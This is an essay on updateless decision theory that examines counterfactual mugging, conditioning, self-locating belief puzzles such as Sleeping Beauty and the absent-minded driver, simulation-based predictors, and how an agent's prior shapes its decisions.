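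Schwarz also distinguishes poor senses from poor reasoning, since an imperfect thermometer does not make its owner irrational. Isaacs and Russell describe a person whose credence that their brother will be admitted to a music school can only be 0, one half or 1. After the brother wins a competition, his chance of admission is 90 per cent. By the Brier score, certainty is better, because its expected penalty is 0.1 while a credence of one half has a penalty of 0.25. By the logarithmic score, one half is better, because certainty carries a one-in-ten risk of an infinite loss. Schwarz thinks we can ask which available credence is least bad, but should add that all of them are wrong.

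These rules agree for the agent that Dai criticises, at least as he describes it. The agent receives a string of bits, knows exactly which string it received, and carries out its plans without error. The possible strings of a given length are mutually exclusive and cover every case. Conditioning on the string is therefore the same as conditioning on having received it, and doing so has the highest expected accuracy.

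But accuracy is also the wrong standard for deciding whether to pay Omega. After the agent sees heads, the most accurate credence in heads is one, and a credence of one half would incur a Brier penalty of 0.25. Like the derivation of conditioning from planning, these results assume that an agent's response in one situation does not affect its score in another. Isaacs and Russell state part of this assumption explicitly, requiring that the states an agent considers do not settle which rule it plans to follow. They point out that otherwise the probability of a state would vary with the plan. In counterfactual mugging, the plan does not change the coin's probabilities, but it does change what the agent receives on tails. The agent can therefore hold exactly the beliefs that Greaves and Wallace recommend and still not know whether to pay.

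### Conditioning on one's own output

UDT itself contains another candidate for the right proposition. To score an output Y, the first version of the theory uses the probability that the world-programs would run in a certain way if the agent's program S returned Y on input X. If we read this as an ordinary conditional probability, the agent is conditioning on

"S returns Y on input X".

This proposition describes what the program S would do with input X, so it can be true in a world where S never receives X, whereas "S has received input X" is false in every such world.

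In counterfactual mugging, X is seeing heads and receiving Omega's request. The table shows the results when the agent conditions on its output alone and when it also conditions on its input, using the balances from Dai's program.

| The agent conditions on | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S returns "pay" on X | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5,050 |
| S returns "refuse" on X | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100 |
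| S returns "pay" on X, and X has happened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S returns "refuse" on X, and X has happened | 1 | 0 | 100 |

S's output on X provides no information about how a fair coin landed, so conditioning on it leaves heads and tails each at probability one half. It does provide information about Omega's prediction, and so about what the agent receives on tails. An evidential reasoner that has seen heads uses the bottom two rows and refuses to pay, whereas the agent under UDT uses the top two and pays.

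In UDT1.1, Dai's repaired version, the agent goes further and considers propositions of the form "S implements policy f". Such a proposition covers every input at once and does not imply that any particular input has arrived.

The reader who complained in 2010 was therefore partly right, because an agent can follow UDT and still use conditional probabilities. But calling this "updating" is a loose use of the word, since people who update learn something and keep it. A UDT agent supposes that it returns "pay", works out the consequences, then drops that supposition and tries "refuse".

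The probabilities also may not be ordinary conditional ones. Dai did not specify the mathematical intuition that supplies them, and it is unclear what it means to condition on a mathematical fact such as a program's output. But putting "X has happened" back into the condition would not solve either problem.

### Conditioning as indifference

One can also interpret conditioning as a change in what the agent cares about. On this reading, an agent that conditions still accepts that the coin could have landed the other way. It keeps its original weights but stops caring about worlds in which it does not exist as the observer making this decision.

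The mathematics permits this. Suppose that an agent has observed E and is considering act a. It gives each world its prior weight, but counts the utility of any world outside E as zero. The total is

Σ P(w) × U(a, w), summed over the worlds in E,

which equals P(E) multiplied by the expected utility of a after conditioning on E. As long as the agent's choice does not affect which worlds are in E, P(E) is the same for every act, so both methods rank the acts in the same order. From the agent's behaviour alone, nobody could tell whether it thinks the other worlds are impossible or does not care about them.

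An agent that refuses Omega might be making a mistake about probability if conditioning expresses a belief. But if conditioning expresses indifference, the agent doesn't care about the tails world, like the agent in the previous section that gave a dollar on tails no value. Dai could then object to the agent's preferences, but it would be harder for him to call them an error in reasoning.

The agent's concerns must be very narrow for it to refuse. The agent exists on both sides of the coin, and on tails it has the same bank account. If it were indifferent only to worlds in which it does not exist, it would still care about the $10,000 and would pay. To refuse, it must be indifferent to every world in which it does not have this particular experience, including a world that was identical until the coin landed. Few selfish people have concerns this narrow. The agent cared about both sides before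 the toss, so its concerns must also shrink each time it observes something.

The reading has stranger consequences when a choice affects whether the observer exists. Suppose a distant colony is equally likely to survive, which is worth 1,000 units of utility to the agent, or die out, which is worth 0. Omega, a perfect predictor, has a button whose only effect is to lower the utility of whoever presses it by 1 unit. If the colony survives, Omega gives the agent the button only if it predicts that the agent would press it. If the colony dies out, Omega gives the agent the button only if it predicts that the agent would not press it.

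| | Would press | Would not press |
|---|---|---|
| Colony survives | 999, has the button | 1,000, no button |
| Colony dies out | 0, no button | 0, has the button |
| Average by the prior | 499.5 | 500 |
| Average given that the agent has the button | 999 | 0 |
| Average by the prior, counting worlds without the button as zero | 499.5 | 0 |

The sensible choice is not to press the button, because pressing has a downside and cannot help the colony. An agent using UDT makes this choice. An agent that conditions on having the button, and treats its choice as evidence, presses it, because if it has the button and presses, the colony must have survived. The agent still presses if conditioning is taken to mean that it is indifferent to worlds where no observer has the button. It then knows that it cannot affect the colony, but its choice determines which world contains an observer with the button,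 and it cares only about that world.

Conditioning is only partly responsible for this. A causal reasoner that conditions on having the button will not press it, since pressing loses 1 unit whatever happened to the colony. The example is therefore an argument against combining conditioning with the use of one's own choice as evidence, and a defender of conditioning could give up using choices as evidence.

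Another objection applies specifically to the indifference reading. Adding the same number to all of an agent's utilities normally doesn't affect its choices, which depend only on differences between utilities. Suppose that an agent will exist only if Omega predicts that it would press a button, and that the resulting world has a utility of −5. Suppose also that a world without the agent counts as zero, whatever its original utility. The agent should then not press. If 10 is added to the utility of every outcome, the world with the agent has a utility of 5 and the world without it still counts as zero, so the agent should press. To apply the indifference reading, one must therefore assign a value to the agent's absence. Ordinary conditioning requires no such number, which suggests that indifference is not the correct interpretation of it.

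### Why a better proposition is not enough

We can now say exactly when choosing a different proposition would make the agent pay. Assume that the agent cares only about its final balance and weights outcomes by its credences after conditioning. Let E be any proposition that has positive probability and is true only if the coin landed heads. No possibility makes both E and tails true, so

P(tails | E) = P(tails and E) / P(E) = 0.

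The expected balance is then 1 × 0 + 0 × 10,100 = 0 if the agent pays and 1 × 100 + 0 × 100 = 100 if it refuses, so it refuses. The size of the prize, Omega's accuracy and the probability of heads before the toss don't change this. Adding the agent's own choice to E doesn't either, because "E, and I pay" also entails heads.

This covers "the coin landed heads", "I saw that it landed heads", and "Omega asked me for money, as it does only on heads". It also covers "I learned that the coin landed heads" if the agent can learn only truths. In the 2010 discussion, one commenter suggested that an agent using timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky was then developing, could update on heads and still pay, because it would add the winnings on tails to its total. But tails has zero weight after the update, so the agent would have to go back to its earlier weights to count those winnings.

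The solution to Monty Hall therefore cannot work here. The contestant conditioned on too little and should have used the more specific proposition that Monty opened door 3. Every proposition more specific than "the coin landed heads" still entails heads, so an agent that wants a reason to pay must condition on something less specific than what it knows. This conflicts with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that one should take one's total evidence into account, which Fallis and Lewis use to explain the contestant's mistake. Someone who says that the agent should have updated on the right proposition cannot appeal to that principle in both problems.

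If the agent conditions on a proposition compatible with both heads and tails, tails keeps some probability t. Its expected balance is then 10,100 × t if it pays and 100 if it refuses, so it pays if t is above 100/10,100, or just under 1 per cent. The agent may condition on such a proposition because it ignores its observation when it chooses, as UDT requires, or because its evidence leaves tails possible. Ordinary doubts about its eyesight don't leave tails possible, because Omega, which is always honest, has told it that the coin landed heads. The agent would need some reason to think that it could see and hear exactly the same things if the coin had landed tails, and it would have one if Omega makes its prediction by running the agent.

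## Evidence about which copy or moment one is

An agent that might be running inside Omega's prediction does not know whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. To find out, it would need self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* begins with two problems about such evidence and puts Newcomb's problem near the end. Dai recalled that in 1997 he was already thinking about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied.

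The philosopher John Perry gave an example of how this evidence differs from the ordinary kind. A man with amnesia is lost in a library and finds a detailed biography of himself. Even if it includes the aisle where its subject is standing, he cannot find his way out unless he learns that he is the subject.

### Why conditioning struggles with it

Conditioning can never take away a certainty, because a possibility with probability zero stays at zero. But someone who is certain on Monday that it is Monday ought to be certain on Tuesday that it is not. We can usually avoid this problem by putting the date in the proposition, since "it rains on Monday 3 March" does not become false the next day, but this only works if we know the date.

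Copying an agent causes a different problem, because the earlier argument that conditioning is the best plan assumed that each possible world contains exactly one observation by the agent. Suppose two copies wake in identical rooms with identical memories. Their world contains two observations, and even a complete description of it would not let either copy work out which room it is in. "I am in room 1" and "I am in room 2" are not rival accounts of the world, because each is true of one copy in the same world.

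### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga brought to philosophers' attention in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

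Halfers answer one half, arguing that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. Thirders answer one third, arguing that she might be waking on Monday after heads, Monday after tails or Tuesday after tails, and that these three awakenings would be equally common if the experimenters repeated the experiment many times.

Philosophers still disagree. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty has dreams. While dreaming, she has a credence of one half in heads and does not know whether the experimenters will wake her that day. Waking is then ordinary evidence against heads. For example, if she gives equal credence to the four combinations of coin and day while dreaming, waking rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and her credence in heads falls to one third.

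Halfers also disagree about how to extend their answer to other cases. One proposal is to condition only on what the evidence implies about the world, such as "Beauty has this experience at least once". Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty on both days, erase her memory in between, and show her the result of a different fair coin each day. On Sunday she thinks there is an even chance that the coins will match. If she wakes and sees heads, she can eliminate only the case of two tails under this rule. The coins match in one of the three remaining cases, so her credence in a match falls to one third. It would also fall to one third if she saw tails, so she can predict the change on Sunday.

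Bets do not settle the matter, because it is unclear what a bet at one awakening implies about the others. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, has a good example. A journey starts at X and has an even chance of ending at A. Otherwise it continues to Y, and from there it is equally likely to end at B or C. At X and again at Y, the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the journey ends at C. At the start a ticket has one chance in four of winning, so it is worth only $25. But a passenger who buys at every opportunity expects to gain

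1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × (200 − 60) = $5,

because the ticket at Y is worth $50.

A passenger who cannot tell X from Y, and reasons as a thirder, gives X a probability of 2/3 and Y a probability of 1/3. C then has a probability of 1/3, and the ticket is worth about $33, so she buys it. A halfer still gives C a probability of 1/4. If she considers only the ticket in front of her, she refuses it, but if she takes buying it as a sign that she buys at both places, she expects the $5 and buys it. Conitzer found in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that in games like this one, where the gains from separate choices add up, a thirder who considers only what each choice causes gets the highest ex ante payoff, while a halfer sometimes does not.

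### The absent-minded driver

A choice is harder to judge when its value depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel (1). When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

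If he plans to continue with probability p at every junction, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p). The plan's ex ante value is

V(p) = p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

He gets 1 if he always continues and an average of 1.25 if he tosses a coin at each junction. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an average of 4/3.

Now he arrives at a junction. On this plan he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so three out of every five junctions he meets are first junctions. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. They observe that this calculation only looks like Bayes' rule. A driver can meet both junctions on one trip, so the probabilities of meeting them add to 5/3, and dividing by 5/3 does not rule out any possible trip.

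Suppose he then reconsiders and looks for the best p to use from here on. He maximises

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

where 4 − 3p is the value of being at the second junction. The answer is 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. But V(1/3) is only 1, so a driver who always reasons this way does worse than one who keeps to the plan. He wants to change his mind although his tastes are the same and he has learned only that he has reached a junction, which he was certain he would do.

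He values the trip differently at the junction even if he keeps the same plan. In the bar he thought it was worth 4/3, and there he thinks it is worth 1.6. As Grove and Halpern pointed out, he would now refuse a buyout that he would have called fair before he set off.

Letting the credence vary with p, instead of holding it at 3/5, does not correct the error. A driver who continues less often is less likely to be at the second junction, so the quantity to maximise becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. This plan has an ex ante value of about 1.28, still lower than that of the original plan. The calculation is wrong because it counts a trip through both junctions twice, though the driver is paid for it only once.

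Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only what he does there, and cannot change his choice at the other junction, "where he isn't". If he continues at the first junction, he will continue again at the second with probability 2/3 and exit for home with probability 1/3, so his expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

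| Choice now | Value if first junction | Value if second junction | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 |

With the same credence of 3/5, the driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein question this assumption. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind at one junction as a one-time event that is no evidence of what he will do at the other, where his circumstances are identical. Evidential and causal reasoners will answer this differently.

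Piccione and Rubinstein also think that the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to continue at both junctions. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. But if he is someone who exits, he must be at the first junction, where exiting is worth 0, so he should continue. He therefore has a reason to deviate from either plan, even if he controls only the present choice. An updateless driver avoids this problem because he compares only the two plans' ex ante values and picks the plan worth 1.

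### Which beliefs support the ex ante plan

Piccione and Rubinstein proved a general theorem that implies the driver's indifference, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it. Suppose an agent reasons as a thirder, giving each situation it might be in a credence proportional to how often it expects to be there. If it also considers only what its present choice causes, it never has a reason to depart from the best ex ante policy.

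If the driver becomes slightly more likely to continue, V(p) changes by the sum of the effects at each junction, weighted by how often he reaches it. A thirder's credences are these weights divided by a constant, so the causal comparison at a junction has the same sign as the slope of V. At the best plan, V(p) peaks, so its slope is zero. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer used this connection to identify every policy that such an agent would keep, which I will call stable. A policy is stable if and only if no slight shift towards any one act would, to first order, raise its ex ante value.

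In 2010 Briggs argued that evidential reasoners should instead be halfers. A halfer who reaches a junction still gives every complete trip its original probability. If he also takes his choice of p to settle what he does at both junctions, he calculates V(p) itself. For each combination, the table shows the resulting probability of continuing and its ex ante value.

| | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
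|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.53, worth 1.28 |
| Halfer | 0.74, worth 1.32 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

The causal halfer goes wrong because he underestimates how likely he is to be at the second junction. On the best plan he gives it a credence of only 1/3, so continuing seems worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) adopts the two combinations that support the best plan, and notes that they agree whenever the agent cannot meet the same situation twice in one trip. Since halfers and thirders can both support the best plan with a suitable decision rule, the payoffs do not show which of them has the right credence.

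Neither combination is completely safe. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs a set of bets that guarantees an evidential reasoner a loss, whether the reasoner is a halfer or a thirder. The argument requires that a choice be evidence about choices made with different but symmetrical information, as when one copy sees a black wall and the other a white one. For a causal reasoner, *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (Board) finds that the best plan can be unstable if the driver's evidence does not sort the junctions into separate groups.

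A stable policy can also be a bad one. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, he should always continue. But if his policy is to always exit, he is sure that he is at the first junction, and that if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0. Exiting now gives him 1, so he keeps to a policy worth half as much as the best one. Better self-locating beliefs would not help him, because he already knows where he is. An updateless driver compares the two policies directly and continues.

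Cooper and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which twins face a prisoner's dilemma and one of them must choose twice. Three policies are stable for the other twin: cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy available; never cooperating; and cooperating with probability 0.36, which has the lowest ex ante value of any policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that causal reasoners who can randomise always have at least one stable policy, but the result does not help them find the best one.

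### If Omega runs the agent's program

Some philosophers and computer scientists have used self-locating uncertainty to defend taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an agent with a credence of one half in each possibility expects to gain 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 by taking only the closed box instead of both. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the prediction, so it does not have to believe that it can affect a prediction already made.

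We can treat counterfactual mugging the same way. Suppose that after tails, Omega runs the agent's program, shows it a simulated coin that landed heads and asks it for $100. If the program agrees, Omega pays the real agent $10,000. "I see heads and Omega is asking me for $100" is then true of a real run after heads and of a simulated run after tails.

| Which run this is | Credence | Effect of paying on the real balance |
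|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/2 | −100 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/2 | +10,000 |

An agent that conditions on its experience and considers only what its choice causes expects to gain 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950 by paying, the same amount it expected before the toss. Halfers and thirders agree here because the agent is run once whether the coin lands heads or tails. The previous section's proof that an agent certain of heads will refuse does not apply, because this agent is not certain that the real coin landed heads.

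The agreement with the ex ante calculation holds if we change the details. If Omega runs the simulation whichever way the coin lands, there is an extra simulated run after heads, and the answer in that run has no effect. A thirder then has a credence of 1/3 in each of three runs and expects paying to gain 9,900/3 = $3,300. The agent has 1.5 runs on average, so the total expected gain is again 1.5 × 3,300 = $4,950. In another variant, Omega is fallible. Cooper and colleagues model a fallible predictor as one that sometimes simulates the agent and otherwise guesses at random. If Omega is right with probability r, it simulates with probability 2r − 1, and paying is better if (2r − 1) × 10,000 is more than 100. This requires r to be above 0.505, the same threshold as in the ex ante calculation.

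This defence of paying requires the simulated run to care about money outside the simulation, because the program may stop as soon as it has answered and will never spend the $10,000. Dai's agent cares about the balance in the real world, so it pays. An agent that cares only about what happens to this particular run has no reason to pay, because it gains nothing by paying whether it is real or simulated. The agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from reality. Omega's simulated messenger says that the coin landed heads when it landed tails, so Nesov's stipulation that Omega is always honest cannot cover what Omega tells a simulation.

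A more serious limitation is that Omega might predict without simulating anything. It could read the agent's code and prove that the agent will pay, just as Bob can judge Alice's character without creating a copy of her. Then nobody is asked for money after tails, so an agent that hears the request can be certain of heads. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction, because anything sure to act exactly as it does should count as a copy. The calculation would then still hold, but the agent would have to give substantial credence to being a step in somebody else's proof, which many people would rule out even if they were unsure whether they were in a simulation.

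Cooper and colleagues' mathematics does not require literal simulations. Their most general method weights each thing that depends on the agent by how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. If the agent's credences are proportional to these weights, the best ex ante policy is stable. The method requires the response to be smooth, so it can break down if a tiny change in policy has a large effect, as it might with a predictor that rewards only agents who are absolutely certain to pay. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one problem with such a jump, no reasonable self-locating beliefs would make a causal reasoner keep to the best policy.

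The simulation reply also has the weakness that bad policies can be stable, because each policy supports the beliefs that make it look sensible. Suppose the predictor in MacAskill's story of the two boxes simulated the person looking at a bomb. Someone whose policy is to take the left box almost never meets a real bomb. If they see one, they can conclude that they are almost certainly in the simulation, where taking the left box keeps the real person safe. Someone whose policy is to take the right box meets a real bomb nearly every time. They think there is an even chance that this one is real, so they take the right box again and lose $100. An updateless agent avoids this problem by using the prior to compare the two policies.

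### Choosing without self-locating probabilities

Another response is to stop using probabilities about which copy or moment one is. Yudkowsky argued for this in 2009 with a case he called an updateless dilemma. A coin toss determines how twenty copies of you are divided between green and red rooms. After heads, eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red. After tails, two wake in green rooms and eighteen in red. You care equally about all the copies. Somebody then asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. The money changes hands only if they all say yes.

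| Coin | Copies in green rooms | Copies in red rooms | Total if all in green rooms say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 | 2 | 18 − 6 = 12 |
| Tails | 2 | 18 | 2 − 54 = −52 |

You wake in a green room. Nine out of ten copies who wake in green rooms do so after heads, so your credence in heads is 0.9 and you expect a yes to gain 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60. But before the toss, saying yes in green rooms had an expected value of 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20, so you would have wanted every copy to say no.

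Aumann and colleagues' correction is not enough to prevent this loss. Suppose you control only your own answer and expect the others in green rooms to say yes. Your answer then determines the outcome however the coin landed, and saying yes still seems to gain $5.60. If you expect the others to say no, your answer makes no difference. Everyone saying yes and everyone saying no are therefore both stable policies, and you can't pick the better one by conditioning. Under UDT1.1, you compare the whole policies using the prior and answer no.

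Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on artificial intelligence and existential risk, developed this approach into anthropic decision theory. The agent finds all the decisions linked to its own, meaning those that must come out the same way. It then chooses as if it controlled all of them, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and assigning no probability to being one copy or another.

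Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She will make the same choice at every awakening. If she cares about her total winnings, buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she will pay up to 67 cents. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x,

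and she will pay at most 50 cents. A thirder who looked at one ticket in isolation would pay the first price and a halfer the second. In Armstrong's theory the two prices come from different preferences, and both Beauties give the coin a probability of one half.

This explains why arguments about bets have not settled the dispute between halfers and thirders, but it does not help someone who just wants to know whether it is Monday. It also requires Beauty to decide how to combine the interests of her different awakenings. If she cares only about the person having this awakening, she has a preference that she could not have described on Sunday, and the ex ante calculation does not specify how to count it.

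## What an updateless agent takes from its prior

Armstrong's Beauty judges her plans by the probabilities she had before the experiment began. An updateless agent always relies on its prior in this way, which adds force to Dai's other charge that the prior itself may be wrong.

### Worlds that no program can run

Dai hoped that UDT would help with the prior too. One of the puzzles in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* is how to avoid assuming that we live in a computable universe. UDT's utility function can cover uncomputable mathematical structures, because the agent can take a world into account without running it. It only has to work out, by proof or informed guessing, what difference its policy would make there.

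Suppose an updateless agent can pay a dollar to save the distant people whose minds depend on uncomputable physics. If it gives their world a weight of one in a billion, a trillion people live there, and it values each life at only a dollar, then paying is worth 10^(−9) × 10^12 = $1,000 by its prior. This exceeds the $1 cost, so the agent pays.

UDT allows uncomputable worlds to count but doesn't determine their weights, so the weight of one in a billion has to be chosen some other way. Since the weights sum to one, at most n worlds can have a weight of 1/n or more, so all the worlds with positive weight fit on a single numbered list. There are too many mathematical structures for any such list, so every choice of weights gives most of them zero. Weighting structures by the length of their definitions does produce a list, but the list depends on the language of the definitions, and the arguments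 from Tarski's theorem and Berry's paradox show that a richer language would always add to it. A designer could also give UDT the weights of the universal prior, but then the halting oracle would again get zero.

### Weights as degrees of caring

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considered four accounts of what these weights mean. On the first, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. On the second, all possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each is. On the fourth, all of them are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

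Dai thought that all four accounts make the weights look arbitrary. An agent that has observed nothing should be completely ignorant, but any particular set of weights contains information. Someone who inspected a universal prior could work out which universal computer it uses, and nothing the agent knows explains that choice. One could explain the weights by the useful information evolution has built into our genes, but if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, it must have started from a prior of its own, whose weights would also need explaining.

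Dai leaned towards the account based on caring because people may have arbitrary values. He admitted that this adds to the hard problems we already have about values. The account fits the mathematics, since expected utility multiplies each weight by a utility and only the product affects the choice. If an agent halves a world's weight from 1/2 to 1/4 and doubles every utility in that world, so that a utility of 10 becomes 20, its choices stay the same.

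On this account, a prior expresses what an agent cares about, so it cannot be wrong in the way that a forecast can. An agent that gives zero weight to the distant people doesn't care about them, but it isn't mistaken about whether they exist. Someone who objects is criticising its values. A version of Dai's charge still applies, because an expected-utility maximiser cannot easily discover that it cares about the wrong things either. It judges any proposed change in its values by the values it already has.

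A reader objected that the difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be one of taste, and asked why one shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as one would like. Dai answered that people don't care in that way. He asked the reader to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real, and whether he would then spend all his money on lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds where he wins. Someone who would carry on much as before already cares more about simple worlds. The reader agreed this was a good point but said that wishing had never worked for him, which suggested that he didn't live in a world where it does. That inference is sound only for someone who already gives more weight to worlds where the future resembles the past.

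### Lizard worlds

Most decision problems assume a prior that matches the story, which hides how much the prior matters. In counterfactual mugging, the agent assigns even odds to the coin and no weight to anything else. A more realistic agent would have to learn that it was dealing with Omega, so it would need a broad prior that includes many worlds other than its own. Demski (2024) argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that an agent that keeps all these worlds at their original weights may never act on what it has learned.

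His main example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants admire conditioning. They reward anyone whose policy is to choose as a conditioning agent would, leaving aside the reward itself. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World probability p and Earth probability 1 − p, and that the reward is R dollars. Refusing Omega on Earth is then the better policy if

p × R > (1 − p) × 4,950.

At even odds, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If Lizard World has one chance in a million, the reward must be about $5 billion. The calculation stays the same even if the agent has lived on Earth for decades and has excellent evidence that it will never meet a lizard. No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The lizards could just as well reward people for wearing a red hat, and an updateless agent on Earth would then wear one.

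Dai doubted that this problem was special to UDT. A Bayesian that conditions might start out confident that a God who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and it would avoid apples all its life. Demski agreed but thought that UDT was worse off. The hypothesis about God keeps its weight under conditioning only because it fits everything the agent can observe before death. A version that made a false prediction about this life would lose its weight, and people could also correct the agent's estimates of the value of its acts. Lizard World makes many false predictions about what someone on Earth will see, but it keeps its weight under UDT.

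Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards a policy there might be one that punishes it, so the two would cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem. He still expected that with a broad prior, imaginary worlds would often influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world, unless someone had designed the prior with this danger in mind.

### Puppies and rainbows

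The same difficulty arises when an agent has to learn what to value. Suppose a very capable machine will fill the universe with whatever people value for its own sake, which is either puppies or rainbows. Its prior gives each possibility a probability of one half, and it will see conclusive evidence before it acts. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, while filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

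Demski compares this case with one in which each hypothesis about value is a "nosy neighbour", meaning it also assigns value to what happens in the world where the other hypothesis is true.

| Policy | Each value counts in its own world | Each value counts in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |
| Do the opposite of what the evidence suggests | 0 | 95 |

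In the first column, following the evidence is best, and an updateless machine learns without difficulty. In the second, if rainbows are what matters, always making them earns 100 in each world, for a total of 200, and half of that is 100. The updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even after seeing conclusive evidence that people value puppies. A machine that conditions on the evidence would discard the rainbow hypothesis and make puppies.

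Suppose that under the nosy rainbow hypothesis, rainbows in the other world are worth a fraction k of their full value. Always making rainbows is then worth 50 + 50k, which exceeds the 95 from following the evidence only if k is above 0.9. But if a universe of puppies were worth only 10 because they were so hard to make, following the evidence would be worth 55, and always making rainbows would be better for any k above 0.1. The danger is greatest when one of the possible values is much easier to satisfy than the other.

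A reader asked how it could make sense to value paperclips even in a world where one values staples. Demski answered that a utility function might count the rainbows that appear in arbitrary computations. Some computations that people in one world can study are good models of the other world, so a hypothesis about value in the first world can depend on what happens in the second. An agent whose utility function ranges over mathematical structures can easily have such concerns. The feature of UDT that lets an agent care about uncomputable worlds therefore also makes nosy neighbours possible.

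Demski argues that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning, so he doesn't need nosy neighbours to make sense. He grants that someone content with UDT could regard these cases as further counterfactual muggings and accept the result. Designers who had built the machine to find out what people value would find the result harder to accept.

### Revising the prior

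Dai thought that a reasonable prior might solve these problems by giving such worlds very little weight. He was not sure that priors are merely subjective, and saw working out what they are and what they should contain as part of "the overall project of philosophy". He thought the examples had more to do with philosophy than with learning. But this raises the question he asked in 2010 again, because if the prior needs philosophical work, the agent or its designer must be able to do that work and act on the result, and UDT has no step for revising a prior.

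In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose such a step for agents that are unaware of some possibilities. When a closed-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it keeps to its original plan. An open-minded agent instead works out what prior it should have had at the start, then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best by that prior.

Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice plays against a predictor who foresees her policy. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will keep going whatever it does. A crazy one never swerves. If the predictor is crazy with probability c, Alice's expected loss is 10c if she always keeps going. If she instead swerves whenever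 the predictor keeps going, she loses 1 against either kind, so this policy is better when c is above 0.1.

Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to keep going. Then the predictor keeps going too, which she had thought impossible, and she realizes it may be crazy. If she decides that she should have given a crazy predictor even odds from the start, continuing has an expected loss of 5, so she swerves. She has written a new prior over a larger set of possibilities and applied UDT to it, without conditioning on what she saw.

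Her open-mindedness also makes her exploitable. A normal predictor can foresee that she will swerve if she starts to worry about crazy predictors, so it keeps going in order to make her worry. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing to this predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both avoid such exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer that it always follow that policy, since the closed-minded Alice crashes into every crazy predictor she meets.

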